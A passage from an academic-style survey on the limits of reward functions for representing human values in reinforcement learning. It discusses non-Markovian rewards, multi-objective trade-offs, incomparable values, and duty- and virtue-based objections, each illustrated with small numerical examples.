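Memory can be necessary even when each value on its own has a Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play scores 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work scores 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives:

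| Plan | Total return |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it puts off work again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves more generally that if values can have different discount factors, no Markov combination of their rewards satisfies a set of standard conditions on rational choice. One of these conditions is that the agent's preferences about tomorrow's action stay the same when tomorrow comes.

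The agent in this example could fix this by storing just one extra number for each value, the weight that value has left. After a day, the weight on play has fallen to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. With those weights, starting work on the second day is worth 2.70 and playing for another day is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

Attitudes to risk can require memory for a similar reason. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that its total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first amount.

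### When one reward can replace a list

A multi-objective MDP keeps a separate reward for each value. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining these rewards only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from some trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot match the rankings produced by strict priority orders, by maximising the smallest return, or by maximising one return while keeping another above a threshold.

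This result is consistent with ethical embedding, in which a large enough weight gives the same best policies as putting ethics strictly first. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking of policies to match, not only the best ones. They consider this stronger requirement more useful because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

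A limit on a value's expected return can violate independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse the agent's preference between them. In the budget example, suppose an agent seeks power but has to keep its expected benevolence return at 0 or above. Sharing the budget returns 0 for power and 9 for benevolence, while seizing it returns 9 and −4.5. The agent prefers sharing because seizing breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's choice takes effect, and if it doesn't, the agent shares the budget. Choosing to share still returns 0 and 9, but choosing to seize now returns 4.5 and 2.25 on average. This respects the limit, so the agent now prefers choosing to seize, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the same kind of reversal with a different example.

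A list of scores with thresholds can also express equal treatment on the two wards. The first score starts at 0, goes up by 1 if the robot uses the "sickest first" rule on ward A, and goes down by 1 if it uses that rule on ward B. It ends at 0 when the wards get the same rule, and at 1 or −1 when they don't. The second score is the negative of the first. The designer can rule out unequal treatment by requiring both scores to be at least −0.5.

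However, if the robot can choose at random, it could toss a separate coin for each ward. Both scores would then average 0, although the wards would get different rules half the time. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a proof by Miura that lists cannot express every task either.

### Values that nobody can rank

Completeness is the target of an objection that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) discuss in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. The argument has two premises:

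1. A reward ranks every pair of options as better, worse or equal.
2. Some values are incomparable, so that none of these three relations holds between certain options. Happiness and justice may be an example.

If both premises are true, no reward can represent the preferences of somebody who holds such values.

Treating incomparable options as equal misrepresents them. If seizing and sharing the budget were exactly equal, a slight improvement in what the group gets from sharing would make sharing better. But someone who finds power and benevolence incomparable may still think neither option is better after that improvement.

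A better reply comes from Chang's own observation that things are comparable only in some respect. A stick may be longer than a billiard ball, but it is not simply "greater". A designer may supply the missing respect by specifying the purpose of the choice. Happiness and justice may have no ranking in the abstract, but hospital staff with one bed to allocate can still judge which patient has the stronger claim to it. This answers the objection only where people can agree on the purpose and on what it implies.

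A list of rewards, one for each value, can represent options that are incomparable across values. It can record that seizing is better for power and sharing is better for benevolence without ranking the two overall. The agent still has to act, so the designer must either add a rule for choosing or have the agent ask a person. A list also doesn't help when options are incomparable within one value. If a designer cannot say whether relieving one patient's pain is more benevolent than protecting another's dignity, a single benevolence score will still rank the two.

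### The reasons behind a preference

De Font-Reaulx objects more broadly that a number for how much somebody values an outcome leaves out why they value it. For example, an algorithm could mistake Miriam's flu vaccine for an end in itself. Two numbers can record how much she values vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps prevent flu.

De Font-Reaulx addresses this by keeping an outcome's intrinsic value separate from its effect on other outcomes. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100, and the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine's effect then has a value of −5 − (−20) = 15. If the injection itself has a value of −1 to her because it hurts, the vaccine's total value is 14. If the vaccine stops working, its total value falls to −1. A system that stored only the 14 could not predict this change.

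The missing structure matters most for outcomes people have never had to choose between. Even without having seen how a stranger behaves around scorpions, De Font-Reaulx is confident that the stranger would not want one in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things people value, such as their health.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) makes a similar point with a legal example. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. A system whose only information was that people had favoured unlimited ownership could not have inferred this.

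An MDP already has part of the structure needed to answer these arguments, because its rewards are separate from its transition probabilities. If its reward for avoiding flu is correct, the expected return from vaccination will fall when the vaccine stops working. The objection is therefore stronger against methods that infer one overall worth from behaviour than against MDPs themselves. De Font-Reaulx agrees that reinforcement learning's models of the environment provide the basic tools for a solution.

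Some of the objection still holds, because the transition probabilities in an MDP are the agent's beliefs, but explaining Miriam's preferences requires *her* beliefs. Preferences about preferences are also hard to represent. Sotala mentions a drug addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. A list of rewards does not solve either problem. Giving vaccination and health separate entries would not show that vaccination serves health, and adding the entries might count the same benefit twice.

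### Values in the choice of states

A score cannot depend on anything the designer leaves out of the features or the states. If a care robot's states do not record whether a patient is lonely, the designer's choice of states has already excluded loneliness from the score.

Some philosophers take this further and argue that people's values lie partly in how they divide up possibilities:

1. People choose among the options and outcomes that they distinguish when they plan.
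2. These distinctions depend on habit, culture and past commitments as well as on current goals.
3. The distinctions influence choices in a systematic way.
4. Whatever influences choices in this way is part of what a person values.

It follows that a reward function, however accurate, leaves out part of a person's values.

A retired nurse might sincerely believe that looking after strangers is no longer her responsibility. At a party she still notices who looks unwell, so she often ends up fetching somebody a chair. If her values were only what she now finds rewarding, this attentiveness would be a leftover habit that she should drop. But she may still care about strangers, in which case she might do better to revise her stated view.

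Experimental evidence supports the second premise. Gerwien and von Stutterheim found in 2018 that French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages describe motion. Such differences probably do not reflect what the viewers wanted at the time.

The fourth premise is easier to doubt. Prejudices and bad habits also influence choices systematically, and few people would count all of them among their values. An opponent can say that the nurse's habit is evidence of what she used to value, or might value on reflection, but is not a value itself.

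The argument also applies less well to a robot whose designer fixes the reward first and then chooses the simplest states that allow good planning, because those states merely reflect the reward. An agent with unlimited computing power could distinguish every possibility, so its distinctions would reveal nothing about its values. But people and most practical agents have to simplify.

Adding more reward functions does not resolve this objection, because they all take the same states as input. The designer has to change the states, for example by asking patients and nurses which differences they notice before deciding what the robot should record.

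### Duties and virtues

Many ethical traditions do not treat morality as maximising anything. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to game it. They also criticise fixed rules, which break down in ambiguous or changing situations, and favour training agents to have virtues.

The objection from duty assumes that a duty forbids an action even when the action would bring about more of what the duty protects. An agent that maximises reward would take that action. Suppose a robot will have to break two promises tomorrow unless it breaks one today. If each broken promise carries a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 1 for breaking one today and 1.8 for waiting. The robot therefore breaks today's promise, whereas somebody with a duty to keep promises would say that it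 must keep it.

Using a list of rewards instead of a single number partly answers this objection, because promises can have a separate score that the agent is forbidden to trade for power or speed. But if that score still counts broken promises, the robot has the same reason to break one now to prevent two from being broken tomorrow. A filter that blocks each forbidden action when it arises comes closer to the duty to keep promises, but it lets the two promises fail tomorrow.

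Ghasemi and Crowley describe virtues as dispositions that hold up when incentives, companions or circumstances change. A return measures only what happens on the trajectories that a policy produces. Abel and colleagues give an example of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so every reward function gives them the same return from the start state. If one agent would lie in that unreached state and the other would tell the truth, we cannot tell from their returns which of them is honest.

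Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies with identical outcomes are equally good. This assumption is reasonable for a delivery task but leaves out much of what people mean by character. Skalse and Abate identify a related group of tasks that depend on what an agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". They prove that a Markov reward usually cannot express these either.

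A designer could reward an agent for copying a fixed policy, giving it 1 whenever it does what a virtuous agent would do. This can reproduce virtuous behaviour, but only if the designer already knows what virtue requires in every state. The agent also gets the same reward for an honest act whether it acts from honesty or for the reward.

One method that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend keeps an agent close to a *virtue prior*, a policy that the designer considers virtuous. The agent maximises

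expected return − λL

where L is the average squared difference between its action probabilities and those of the prior. In an earlier experiment, based on a game about a border inspector, increasing λ made the agent choose the virtuous action more often.

The resulting disposition to be honest disappears if the reward for lying is large enough. Suppose the prior gives truth-telling a probability of 0.9 and lying gains g points. The best probability of telling the truth is then 0.9 − g/(2λ), or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 5 and g = 1, the agent is honest 80% of the time. If the gain from lying rises to 10 and the agent trains again, it always lies. This is hardly the stable disposition that Ghasemi and Crowley want, although their proposal to test agents after changing the incentives would reveal the failure.

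They also propose a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then selects either a virtuous policy or one that maximises good outcomes, depending on the context. They have not yet tested this design in experiments, and they leave open whether any such method can avoid reducing ethics to one number in the end. The virtue prior does not, since the agent still maximises a single quantity. But that quantity is no longer a sum of rewards for states and actions, because the penalty depends on how likely the agent was to act otherwise.
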